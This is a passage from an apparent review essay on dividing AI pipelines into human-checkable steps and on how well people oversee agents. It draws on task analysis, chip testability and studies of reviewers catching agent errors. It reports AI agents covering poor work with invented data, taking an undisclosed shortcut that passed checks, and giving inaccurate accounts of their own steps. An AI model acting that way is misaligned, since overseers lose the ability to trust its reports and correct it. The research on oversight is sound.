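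*AI Agents and Human Performance*, an article from Human Reliability, a consultancy that offers SHERPA analyses, extends the method. In its example, an operator checks a reading and adjusts a valve, and a supervisor approves the change. Adding AI turns these three operations into seven. The AI monitors the reading, alerts the operator and makes the adjustment. The people review the recommendation, confirm or override it, monitor the result and approve the log.

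The article also adds error modes that the human list doesn't prompt an analyst to consider, such as plausible inventions and false supporting evidence. In a story it repeats, an AI system looking for patterns in incident reports returned hundreds of "glass-related" incidents that only mentioned equipment with glass parts. A reviewer who saw only the count would have had no reason to doubt it. The article reports no test of the extended method.

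In the valve example, people are left only with supervision. Human Reliability warns that people are bad at monitoring systems that rarely require intervention, and that they lose the skills to step in. Dividing the task differently might give them a more suitable role.

### Small AI units for railway traffic control

Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans*, propose replacing one large AI system with many small ones that people direct. Their work is part of AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic. They call the small units interpretable primitives, a term from Wahde and Virgolin's *The five Is* (2021). A primitive is a component that does something simple, such as sorting, comparing or fetching, so people can easily understand what it is for and how it works. People set the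 goals and priorities and decide when to use each primitive.

Dettling and colleagues start their search for primitives from a task analysis of real work, based on interviews or observation. Their example is how railway traffic controllers work during a disruption. They rate each unit of the analysis as low, medium or high on the indicators for three criteria.

| Criterion | What the analyst rates |
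|---|---|
| Clear purpose | Whether the unit contributes directly to its goal, what exactly it deals with, and whether its label makes the purpose obvious |
| Traceable process | Whether it performs one clear type of action, and whether somebody can name the inputs it needs |
| Suitable granularity | Whether it is complete in itself, combines with other units without hidden side effects, and is manageable for the people in charge |

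The analyst first rates the smallest subtasks on the three criteria. If a subtask doesn't rate high on all three, the analyst moves up a level and rates the larger unit, repeating this until a unit meets that standard. "Open the timetable", for example, would probably fail because it is only the middle of a larger task, so the analyst would rate that task next.

Dettling and colleagues reject "select the best rerouting strategy" because it combines several actions and trade-offs. A controller who disagreed with the answer couldn't tell whether the system had missed a train, misestimated a delay or given freight too much weight. They consider "identify trains affected by the disruption" at a given place and time a stronger candidate. Its inputs are the planned routes, the blocked section and the time window, and its rule is to include every train whose route crosses that section in that window.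 A controller can use the timetable to check whether any train was wrongly included or left out.

Moving up a level helps when a unit is too small, but it makes a unit that already combines too much even bigger. The method therefore works only if the analyst has already divided the task finely enough, and the paper gives no rule for when to stop dividing. In the tax example, the reverse-charge step both decides who accounts for the tax and calculates the amount. Because these are two types of action, the step would probably score poorly on traceable process. The designer would need to split it, but the bottom-up rating provides no way to do so.

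The scheme leaves rejected tasks, such as choosing a rerouting strategy, to the controller. Many language-model pipelines exist to automate such judgements, and the method offers no way to make those steps easier to check. Wahde and Virgolin proposed their principles as an alternative to black-box language models, so a pipeline that builds each primitive from a model call still has a small black box inside every step.

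Dettling and colleagues state that they have not yet implemented the method or evaluated it empirically. They plan to evaluate the finished primitives for system performance and human acceptance, neither of which measures whether controllers find faults more often.

### Models may not work the way people do

The main objection to this approach is that a task analysis describes how people do a job, and a model may do it differently. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and AI agents on the same tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents' workflows partly matched the human ones, but agents overwhelmingly wrote programs where people used visual interfaces, even for design. If a task analysis of making a poster includes "adjust the layout by eye", an agent that generates the poster with code may have no such step, and a fault in that code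 would have no place in the hierarchy.

The analysis may not even describe the human work correctly. Human Reliability describes intensive-care nurses who sometimes gave urgent medication without a prescription when no doctor was available. This broke hospital rules, and the nurses did not want managers to know. An analyst who relied on the written procedure would have missed this practice.

Part of the objection disappears at the higher levels of the hierarchy, which contain goals instead of methods. Deciding which country's VAT applies is necessary whether a tax adviser reasons it out or a model writes a script. Annett notes that designers sometimes stop the analysis at a level that doesn't depend on a particular device. That would be a sensible level at which to draw a pipeline's boundaries. The designer can then enforce those boundaries by giving each model call only the inputs its operation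 needs.

The designer can also add steps that no analysis of human work would suggest. The survey *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025) lists this as an advantage of having people divide the task, since they can build in checks for known model weaknesses, such as a step that removes irrelevant information before it misleads the model. The disadvantage is that a fixed list of subtasks can't adapt to an unusual input.

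A more direct reply is that the boundaries are meant to help the reviewer, who judges each step by human standards. A tax adviser can tell whether "country A" is right without knowing how the model arrived at it. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) studied people and agents working from a shared hierarchy of subtasks, and suggests that communicating about subtasks is much easier than communicating about individual actions.

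This is a good argument for human-sized records, but the records may not show what the model actually did. The agents in the comparison with human workers often covered up poor work with invented data. A reviewer could approve each stage of such work because it looked like what a competent person would have produced. Even when the records are accurate, a reviewer who knows a step's answer is wrong may not know why, and the human account of how to do the step may suggest the wrong repair.

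The task analyst Annett describes a case in which skilled operators could not say which cues they used for an important decision. Investigators blocked one source of information after another and found that the operators were unconsciously relying on the sound of the machinery rather than the sight of the product. A designer can test a model step in much the same way, by removing or altering one input at a time and checking whether the answer changes.

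## What a reviewer can see at a boundary between steps

To test a step by changing one of its inputs, an overseer must be able to set that input and read the result. Engineers who test computer chips need to do the same at points inside a circuit. A point's controllability is how easily they can set its value, and its observability is how easily they can read it. UMBC's lecture slides *Testability Measures* trace both measures to control theory.

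### Reading a state and setting it

Breuer and Carlan (1982), in *State-of-the-Art Assessment of Testing and Testability of Custom LSI/VLSI Circuits*, explain why a tester needs both control and observation. To find a fault at some point inside a chip, the tester must put that point into a state where the fault would make a difference, and the resulting error must reach an output the tester can read. In a simple example from Technical University Tallinn's *Design for Testability*, two blocks sit in a row with no access between them, so the tester can't observe the first block or control the second.

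An overseer who sees only invoices and bills has the same trouble with the tax pipeline. Suppose, for illustration, that the last step goes wrong only for customers who meet three conditions, and that half of all customers meet each one independently. Only one random test invoice in eight will trigger the fault, but an overseer who can write the earlier records by hand can trigger it at once. Wrong rates are also hard to detect from the bill. If, say, a third of customers account for the tax themselves, about a third of the wrong rates never affect what the supplier charges. *Basic test concepts* makes the same kind of count for a small circuit, where a tester can read one internal point at the output for six of the eight possible inputs and another for only four.

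Chip designers can add test points to read internal signals and control points to set them, but a chip has few spare pins. Breuer and Carlan consider scan-in/scan-out designs the most promising general approach. During testing, these designs link the chip's memory elements into one long chain, so the tester can shift the whole state out or a new one in through one or two extra pins. Scanning makes tests long and becomes impractical for chips with thousands of memory elements. The equivalent in a pipeline is to save every record to a file and let the overseer edit any record and restart from that point.

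A chip tester also works out the correct response before the test, so any other response means a fault. A reviewer who reads "country A" usually has no correct answer to compare it with, and has to judge it from whatever else is visible at the boundary.

### Six ways to show one decision

In the tax example, take the boundary after the jurisdiction step, where Santos's wider workers tended to make their first mistake. The designer could show the reviewer any of six things there. (The entries are illustrative.)

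| What the reviewer sees | Example | Faults it can reveal | Faults it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output alone | "Country A" | A country that has nothing to do with the sale | Any plausible wrong country |
| Output with inputs | "Country A", next to the category, both countries and the customer's status | A mistake in applying the rule to those inputs | Wrong inputs, such as a false category |
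| Stated assumptions | "VAT status missing; assumed a private customer" | A guess that filled a gap | Guesses the step did not list |
| Cited rule | "Services to private customers: supplier's country" | The wrong rule for this kind of sale | The right rule for a false category |
| Full action log | Every lookup, message and tool result | A skipped lookup, or an error message the step ignored | Whatever the reviewer has no time to read |
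| Summary | "Checked the customer's status, then applied the rule for services" | A missing stage | A stage the step carried out badly |

To catch the training manuals error, the reviewer would have needed both the step's inputs and the invoice line, which the step never received.

A reviewer can see from a step's stated assumptions where it lacked information, which its output or a cited rule doesn't show. But the step can state only the assumptions it identifies.

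A reviewer can quickly look up a cited rule, but a model can choose a country first and then find a rule to match. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, warns that a model's account of its own steps is often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

The full log contains the most information but is the hardest to use. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words.

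### Well-formed records with false content

An orchestrator can run four kinds of automatic checks at this boundary without knowing the right answer. A format check confirms that the country is a valid code. A required-field check confirms that no required field is blank. A citation check confirms that the record names a rule and, preferably, that the rule exists. A consistency check confirms that the country follows from the rule and the category. Together they catch cut-off outputs, invented rule numbers and records that contradict each other.

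These checks compare a record with a template, a list or another record, but never with the invoice. The well-formed record in the training manuals case could therefore pass them even though its category and country were false.

Consistency checks are weakest when several errors have the same cause. Santos notes that when errors cluster on the same hard cases, a pipeline gets more whole cases right than if the errors were independent. Suppose each of the five tax decisions is right 90 per cent of the time. If errors are independent, all five are right in 59 per cent of cases, and a wrong record usually has right ones beside it that may contradict it. If all the errors fall on the same tenth of cases, the other 90 per cent are entirely right, but every record in that tenth is wrong and the records may be fully consistent with one another.

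To catch a false record, a check must compare it with something outside the pipeline's own records, such as the invoice or the customer's registration. People can do this, and several recent studies have tested how well.

### Three studies of a browsing agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a system whose agent works in a web browser. Users can edit its plan, take over the browser or approve consequential actions. The standard display lists the agent's actions, with summaries between them and screenshots alongside. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some familiarity with agents.

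In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with the standard display. They had to add a Hawaiian pizza to an online cart, save all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site to a file, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The person and the agent together got the pizza task wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipe task in five of ten, and the aquarium task in ten of twelve, not counting attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

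Many of the mistakes were small but changed the result. In six aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. In the failed pizza order, a well-formed log entry recorded three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser had only two. Checking the cart would have exposed the error.

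Participants found the log wordy and hard to resume reading after doing something else. Four wanted to return to a faulty step, change it and continue from there. They could read the agent's past states but not reset them, so in chip-testing terms they had some observability and little controllability.

The second study compared three shorter displays that the researchers prepared by hand from finished runs. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation display gave a short explanation of the answer with links to screenshots. A specification listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. Participants used each display to judge three answers, two of them wrong, and could always open the full log.

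| Display | Success on wrong answers | Success on right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display was paired with different tasks, so part of the gap may reflect how hard the tasks were. The participants' explanations are probably more informative. Six accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable, and one wrote, "I could follow a similar process as it did". This is overreliance, and the display that focused most on the process had the worst results on wrong answers. A sensible sequence of steps is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step well. The tax pipeline, for example, has a sensible sequence and still produced the €200 bill.

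Participants still needed to see the process. Several used it to find errors. Participants went back to the full log eight times when using the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation display. On average, they liked the full log least of the four displays but ranked it first for helping them verify an answer.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full log. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. The interface marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard one, with about five minutes for each answer. Half of the answers were wrong.

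Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old. Overall accuracy was 77 and 73 per cent, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't consider a meaningful difference. The averages they report imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The small gain came entirely from right answers, of which participants rejected two with the old interface and none with the new. (These counts are a reconstruction from the published averages and do not appear in the paper.)

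The new interface did make people more confident when they were wrong. Those who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for the old interface. The marks may have contributed, because they were based on the agent's own account. If the log wrongly listed a requirement as met, the interface showed a green tick.

With so few participants, the estimates are rough, and the 95 per cent intervals for both accuracy and speed include zero effect. Participants could also do the task themselves in a browser, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. The second study used runs of GPT-4o and the third used GPT-5. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, which Passi and Singh argue can make people complacent.

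### Code that passes its checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, deliberately gave people faulty work that had passed its automatic checks. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked less when a task was unimportant, when they were short of time or when the system had been doing well. Some did this knowingly, while others realised it only after a visible failure, such as a citation to an article that didn't exist.

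In the main experiment, 36 programmers each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment that explained the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect that the checks missed. Participants could hand in their work only after it passed the checks, but the instructions warned that these covered only basic functionality.

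One silent defect was in a function that added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this. Testing a charge together with an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Participants readily spotted the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39 per cent). Dissanayake and colleagues traced where participants stopped checking.

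| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two without a targeted check. The largest share of failures came from participants who did check. In 23 tasks, their checks were generic, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" the code without telling it what to look for. In five tasks, participants produced output that exposed the defect but misread it.

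More skilled programmers fixed more silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to success, since in 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect survived, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who fixed a defect spent longer on the task than those who did not (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8). They also spent more of that time not typing (62 per cent compared with 43), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Typing speed and the amount of cursor movement did not distinguish success from failure, so a reviewer's keystroke count is a poor measure of the quality of the review.

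After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. They then fixed 51 per cent of silent defects, up from 28 per cent. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were better targeted. Participants also seemed more attentive after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence.

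The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) makes the related point that greater transparency helps only once a person's attention is on the system. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that systems could point out which requirements the checks did not cover, which would at least show reviewers where to look. They haven't tested this. Success rates in their study also varied widely by defect, from 8 per cent for one task to 75 per cent for another, so the overall 39 per cent may not apply to other work.

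### Auditing agents in a working laboratory

Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary research tasks in a way scientists would accept. The team examines outputs and logs afterwards instead of watching the agents continuously. Passi and Singh call this practice post-hoc auditing.

In one task, the agent had data on how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. It was supposed to calculate averages for each fly and then average those across the group, but it used one fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the results fell within the permitted margin, and even a reviewer who knew the right answer would have approved them. The team found the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached its numbers. The same shortcut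 could easily give a wrong answer for other flies.

The audit depended on a record of the method and on scientists who knew the laboratory's rule for averaging. Passi and Singh say that overseers need knowledge, observation, control and the chance to intervene in time. Observation and control resemble the chip tester's two requirements. Knowledge matters more here than in chip testing, where the test data already include the correct response. An agent's records are often scattered across plans, tool calls and memory, and may not show why it relaxed a constraint or changed its strategy.

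The project's lead researcher had a quicker check for another task, in which the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. The two legs alternate when a fly walks, so he could see at a glance whether something had already gone wrong. A plot like this is a good record to have at a boundary between steps because the reviewer knows what it should look like.

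A reviewer can still miss some faults at a boundary. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs without errors and the curves still alternate, but each label may belong to the wrong frame.

Passi and Singh recommend letting users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it. In the last Magentic-UI study, people using a similar feature seemed to work faster but caught no more wrong answers. The fieldwork can't show whether such links would help scientists more, because it describes individual cases without measuring how often audits succeed.

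Setting a state would probably work better for the shifted labels than reading one more closely. The laboratory could insert an artificial leg movement that starts at frame 100 and check whether the agent's label starts at that frame or one frame away.

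## Which decompositions people repair fastest

Once a reviewer has noticed a fault, fixing it can take much longer with one division of the work than with another. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how quickly people repaired faulty programs written by a language model. People sometimes received the program as the model wrote it and sometimes the same program divided into functions. A function is a named piece of code that does one job. Like a step in a pipeline, it has inputs and an output, and a programmer can test it separately.

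### Adding up quality over the repair time

Wen and colleagues score a division by its assistive value:

$$\eta(A_d) = \int_0^T \mathrm{eval}(A_d^t)\,dt$$

Here $A_d$ is the divided program, $A_d^t$ is the person's version of it after $t$ minutes, and $T$ is the length of the repair period. The function eval measures quality, which in this study is the share of test cases the program passes. Assistive value is therefore the area under a graph of quality against time. It is higher when a division lets people improve the program more or sooner.

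Suppose two people repair the same program for 60 minutes, each with a different division. (The figures are illustrative.)

| | Division X | Division Y |
|---|---|---|
| Quality at the start | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Quality after the repair | 0.9, from minute 40 | 0.8, from minute 12 |
| Assistive value | 0.4 × 40 + 0.9 × 20 = 34 | 0.4 × 12 + 0.8 × 48 = 43.2 |

Division Y wins even though its final program is worse. If $T$ were longer than 152 minutes, X would win, because its better final program would have had time to make up for the slow start. A program that passes 80 per cent of its tests is still wrong, so Wen and colleagues separately report how many programs pass every test.

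Assistive value combines localisation and repair in one number, so it can't show which of the two a decomposition made easier. It is also weak evidence about detection, because every program in the trial was faulty and people were told to debug it.

### Learning from past repairs

To find out what helps, Wen and colleagues had language models divide each program in five different ways. Programmers repaired the divided programs and then critiqued how the division had helped or hindered them. The researchers looked for pairs of divisions of the same program where one had a much higher assistive value and was strong where the other was weak. They put only five such pairs into GPT-4's prompts as examples, so they didn't have to retrain the model.

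To divide a new program, GPT-4 then starts with an ordinary division, predicts what a programmer would criticise about it, and rewrites it to meet that criticism. Finally, it ranks the rewritten versions and keeps the best.

One of the example pairs concerns a game in which two pirates empty a row of treasure chests. In the weaker decomposition, the function that counts moves also tests whether the game can ever finish. According to the critique, this decomposition followed the syntax of the code and not its logic. The better version puts the test in its own function, `check_validity`.

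A divided program also had to produce the same outputs as the original on the test cases. If it still failed after eight retries, the programmer received the original program. People working with different divisions were therefore repairing essentially the same faults.

### What 30 programmers managed to fix

The trial used 30 competition problems that GPT-4 had failed to solve. Wen and colleagues recruited 30 programmers, mostly students. Eleven were experts, including six medallists from national or international olympiads in informatics. The other 19 could solve medium-level practice problems but rarely hard ones. They worked for 177 hours in total, and nobody debugged the same problem twice.

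| Programs fully correct after repair | Original program | Learned division |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 56.7% | 90% |
| Non-experts | 30% | 63.3% |

Both gains amount to ten of the 30 problems. Non-experts with the learned division did slightly better than experts without it. The division also made both groups faster. Non-experts reached an average pass rate of 68 per cent in 12 minutes instead of 40, and experts sped up by a factor of 2.4.

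Nearly all of the benefit came from hard problems, which Wen and colleagues define as those that took non-experts more than 40 minutes to repair. The benefit was small for problems that took less than 25 minutes, probably because someone who can understand a whole program quickly has less need for a guide to its parts.

The exact times deserve some caution because the instructions gave 30 minutes of debugging as a stopping point, but the results mention repairs of 68 and 74 minutes. Even the March 2025 revision of the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The improvement in fully correct programs is large enough that it probably doesn't depend on how the researchers applied the limit.

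### What the helpful divisions had in common

The most helpful divisions often isolated special cases that a program must handle separately. In one problem, a program had to decide who wins a game with piles of stones. The original program combined two special cases in one long condition. The learned division gave each its own function with a descriptive name, and programmers quickly realised that a third special case was missing. Exemptions and the reverse charge are similar special cases in the tax task, so this result gives some support for making them separate steps.

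Other decompositions helped by moving a difficult piece of code into a simpler subtask. For example, programmers often struggle with nested loops, and a bug in a nested loop is easier to find when the loop is separated from the code around it.

A clear outline of the program's logic could also expose a fault in the whole approach. In a problem about doors and switches, the learned decomposition had a function named `toggle_doors` that called `toggle_single_door`. Programmers could tell from the names alone that the program treated each door separately. But the doors affect one another, so correcting a single line would not have been enough.

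Dividing code as finely as possible did not work as well. Wen and colleagues tested a mechanical rule that puts every loop and every if-statement into its own function. The rule is meant to reduce cyclomatic complexity, a standard measure based on the number of paths through a piece of code.

| Division of the APPS programs | Functions per program | Average complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 5.5 |
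| Every loop and condition | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Ordinary GPT-4 division | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Learned division | 3.1 | 2.4 |

APPS is one of the two collections of programming problems in the study. The mechanical rule produced the most functions and the simplest ones, but people repaired the learned version better and faster, probably because a loop or a condition often doesn't correspond to a task that anyone can judge. Suppose a tax program had one function for "go through the invoice lines" and another for "if the status is 2". A reviewer could read both without learning whether the tax was right. But if a function decided whether the customer accounts for the tax, a tax adviser could check its answer.

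### People choose badly between divisions

Wen and colleagues also tested whether designers could skip these measurements and ask programmers which division they prefer. Three programmers looked at each pair of divisions, without repairing anything, and chose by majority vote the one they expected to be more useful. Wen and colleagues compared these choices, and those of several automatic methods, with the assistive values from real repairs.

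| Method of choosing | Picked the more useful division |
|---|---|
| Programmers' preference | 49.5% |
| Lower cyclomatic complexity | 48.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo without examples | 54.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo with repair examples | 62.5% |
| GPT-4 without examples | 66.7% |
| GPT-4 with repair examples | 78.1% |

The programmers did no better than chance at identifying useful divisions by looking at them. People who had done the repairs were better judges on the whole, since they rated the learned divisions as more helpful than the others. Programmers therefore seem able to recognise a useful division only after working with it.

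Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, found a similar gap on a different task. They asked 126 people to answer 300 multi-step questions, half maths and half trivia, with the help of plans written by language models. For each question, people saw two plans and chose the one they expected to help more, but received one of the two at random. The researchers measured each plan's usefulness by people's accuracy and speed, adjusting for skill.

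The plan most people preferred was the more useful one 52.0 per cent of the time for maths and 55.7 per cent for trivia. Individuals also did about equally well with the plan they had chosen and the one they had rejected. People tended to like shorter plans, and in trivia they liked plans that repeated words from the question. These features were much less predictive of which plan worked.

For one trivia question, people had to name the country where the Auckland Aces' sport originated. People preferred a plan that looked this up in a single search, but when someone tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page. The other plan split the work into two smaller searches, and everyone who used it got the right answer. Nobody could have predicted this from the plans alone, because the problem was in the search tool's response.

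Balepur and colleagues studied plans for answering questions, not divisions of faulty work, so their study doesn't replicate the repair result. GPT-4o also picked the useful plan only slightly more often than people did, scoring 58.7 per cent for maths and 56.3 per cent for trivia. It had no examples of which plans had helped, though, and such examples improved both models in the programming study. For a pipeline, the practical advice is to time a few real repairs with each candidate division before choosing one. Asking reviewers which division they like best takes less effort, but their answers may not predict anything about repair.

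### AI reviewers and divided programs

Wen and colleagues also tested whether the learned divisions helped models review programs. GPT-4 judged whether its own programs were correct and then tried to repair them.

| GPT-4 reviewing its own programs | APPS | Code-Contests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, original program | 10.2% | 26.7% |
| Correct judgements, learned division | 42.9% | 62.5% |
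| Programs fully correct before repair | 18.3% | 6.3% |
| Fully correct after repair, original program | 18.3% | 6.3% |
| Fully correct after repair, learned division | 21.7% | 12.5% |

GPT-4's judgement improved a lot, but from a very low starting point. At first it was right less often than a coin toss would be, presumably because it accepted most of the faulty programs as correct. With the learned division, it still did worse than chance on APPS. GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model, also improved when it judged GPT-4's APPS programs, from 6.1 to 22.4 per cent.

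Repair improved much less than judgement. The gain was four more correct programs out of 120 on APPS and six more out of 96 on Code-Contests. Correctly identifying a program as wrong evidently did not often enable GPT-4 to fix it.

Both models date from 2023, and current ones are far better at programming. A stronger reviewer might find problems like these easy, and would then probably gain as little from a division as people did on easy problems. It might also gain from a division on much harder problems that the older models couldn't have repaired however they were divided. We can't tell from these results which is more common.

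### Data analysts who felt more in control

In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) also compared divided with undivided work, but found no gain in speed or success from dividing it. They built three tools in which GPT-4 Turbo writes code to answer a question about a dataset.

| Tool | How it divides the task | What the user can change |
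|---|---|---|
| Chat | Lists its assumptions, then solves the whole task at once | Only the prompts |
| Stepwise | Handles one subgoal at a time, such as cleaning a column | The assumptions and code for each subgoal |
| Phasewise | Goes from assumptions to a plan to code, each covering the whole task | All three |

Eighteen people who regularly analysed data in Python did two tasks with each tool. The researchers had altered the tasks so that the AI always made mistakes without help. One task was to find the five highest-rated Nivea products. The AI missed some of Nivea's sub-brands and failed to clean up the ratings column. Participants had to say when they believed the answer was correct. If a mistake remained, the experimenter gave them a hint and they carried on.

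| | Chat | Phasewise | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks not completed (of 36) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Hints needed | 13 | 10 | 8 |

The difference in hints was not statistically significant, and there were too few failures to compare. Completion times didn't differ significantly either, though participants were slightly faster on average with the chat tool. These times are only approximate because participants were thinking aloud as they worked.

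Participants had much more favourable impressions of the divided tools. They felt more in control with both, and said the AI's work was easier to check and correct. One participant was happy to edit the stepwise tool's output because each step was only a couple of lines. However, people found the amount of information on the phasewise tool's screen overwhelming.

Some people avoided repairing early steps. Both divided tools regenerated everything after an edited step, which erased any edits the user had already made to later steps. Users also had more to read, because a small change could alter all the code that followed. One participant wanted the tool to highlight the parts that an edit had made invalid instead of replacing them. A pipeline could do this with a dependency matrix like the one for the tax task.

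Participants also created better records when the existing ones didn't help. The AI's code sometimes computed the final result directly or overwrote its intermediate tables, which left nothing to inspect. One participant added a step to the plan that displayed a couple of groups from the data to check by hand.

### Why one study found a speed-up and the other did not

The tasks in the two studies differed in difficulty. Participants in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' study completed 101 of 108 tasks within the 15-minute limit, sometimes with hints, so a better tool could hardly have raised the success rate. Problems that people could fix in that time would have counted as easy in the programming study, where easy problems also showed little improvement.

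They also differed in what people knew about the faults. The programmers knew their program was wrong, and could keep submitting it to an automatic judge until it passed every test. The data analysts had to decide for themselves whether anything was still wrong, and in 31 of the 108 tasks they declared success too early. A decomposition can help someone find the code that selects Nivea products, but they still need to know that Nivea has sub-brands.

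An older experiment on code review fits this explanation. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), 28 developers reviewed changes to a program, either as one large set or as several smaller, coherent ones. Dividing the changes reduced false reports of problems but did not help reviewers find more real defects.

The quality of the divisions may also matter. Wen and colleagues chose theirs by learning from real repairs, and these beat GPT-4's ordinary divisions. Kazemitabaar and colleagues had the model fill in a fixed prompt format, without using repairs to choose the divisions. Their baseline, a chat tool, was also stronger than an undivided program because it listed its assumptions and let people inspect intermediate results.

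Finally, users of the stepwise tool had to work through every step, even the correct ones, before they saw an answer. The programmers started with a complete program and could go straight to any function that looked suspicious. Several of the data analysts said they would have preferred to see a result first and correct it afterwards.

Neither study can separate these explanations, and the second, with 18 participants, could easily have missed a moderate effect. Difficulty and the automatic judge seem to be the most important explanations. It would be fairly easy to test this by giving programmers the same learned divisions with and without access to the judge.

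### Dividing work after it is finished

Wen and colleagues divided programs that GPT-4 had already written, so the speed-up in the trial shows how much division can help a reviewer when it doesn't affect the quality of the work. When they instead asked GPT-4 to write its programs in divided form from the start, the share of fully correct ones on APPS fell from 18.3 to 16.7 per cent. That is a difference of only two programs out of 120, but the average share of tests passed also fell, from 41.5 to 37.4 per cent. Division may also affect quality in a pipeline with several model calls, because each boundary changes what the next call reads.

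This suggests that some pipelines could instead have one model call do the work and a second call divide the result for the reviewer. This is a good option for code, because the program contains everything that determines its behaviour. A computer can also run the original and divided versions to check that they agree, though only on the available test cases.

Having a second call write down the steps behind the first call's answer would be a worse option for a tax decision, because nobody can rerun the first call's reasoning to check that it followed those steps. A reviewer might correct a mistake in the steps that is unrelated to the real fault. Separate calls with limited inputs are safer in such cases, even if they are somewhat less accurate.

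### Faults that people tend to overlook

Wen and colleagues did not test their divisions on subtle errors that people tend to miss, and they list this as a limitation. Divisions may help least with such errors, since a sensible function name can make faulty code look more trustworthy. But they could also help if the error is more obvious in a short function than in a long program.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They collected answers from more than 420 non-specialists on questions that ranged from fact-finding to spotting deception. In one condition, GPT-5-mini divided each question into subtasks, answered them, and passed the ones it was unsure about to a person. It then combined all the answers. People were therefore answering individual subtasks rather than repairing a finished result.

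| Type of question | Change in accuracy with subtasks |
|---|---|
| Questions about a long text (QuALITY) | +25 points |
| Expert-level academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | +18 points |
| Fact-finding with web search (FACTS Search) | +10 points |
| Detecting deception (three datasets) | 0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | −41.7 points |

These figures come from 122 questions across eight datasets, or about 15 per dataset, so each figure is very rough. People's answers also contributed little to the gain on long texts, because the model passed them only 0.5 per cent of those subtasks.

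In the deception task, Xu and colleagues could see what went wrong. When a conversation was about gardening, GPT-5-mini divided it into questions about the gardening advice. None of the questions was about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so people could answer every one correctly and still miss the deception.

A reviewer of the tax pipeline could make the same mistake by checking the category, the country and the rate separately without checking whether the supplier described the goods honestly. Xu and colleagues propose prompts that keep the original question in view when the model divides a deception task, but haven't tested them. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) also treats it as an open problem which tasks people can usefully divide and how to preserve the purpose of the review when they do.

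## How large each step should be and how often to check

Small steps are usually easier to judge than large ones, but they create more boundaries where someone might need to check. A designer has to decide how much work goes into each step and how many steps run between checks. These decisions are separate because a reviewer can let several steps run before looking at any of them.

### Multiplying the accuracy of the steps

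Suppose a pipeline has $d$ steps, and step $i$ is right with probability $p_i$. If every step has to be right and the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that the whole chain is right is

$$A = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_d.$$

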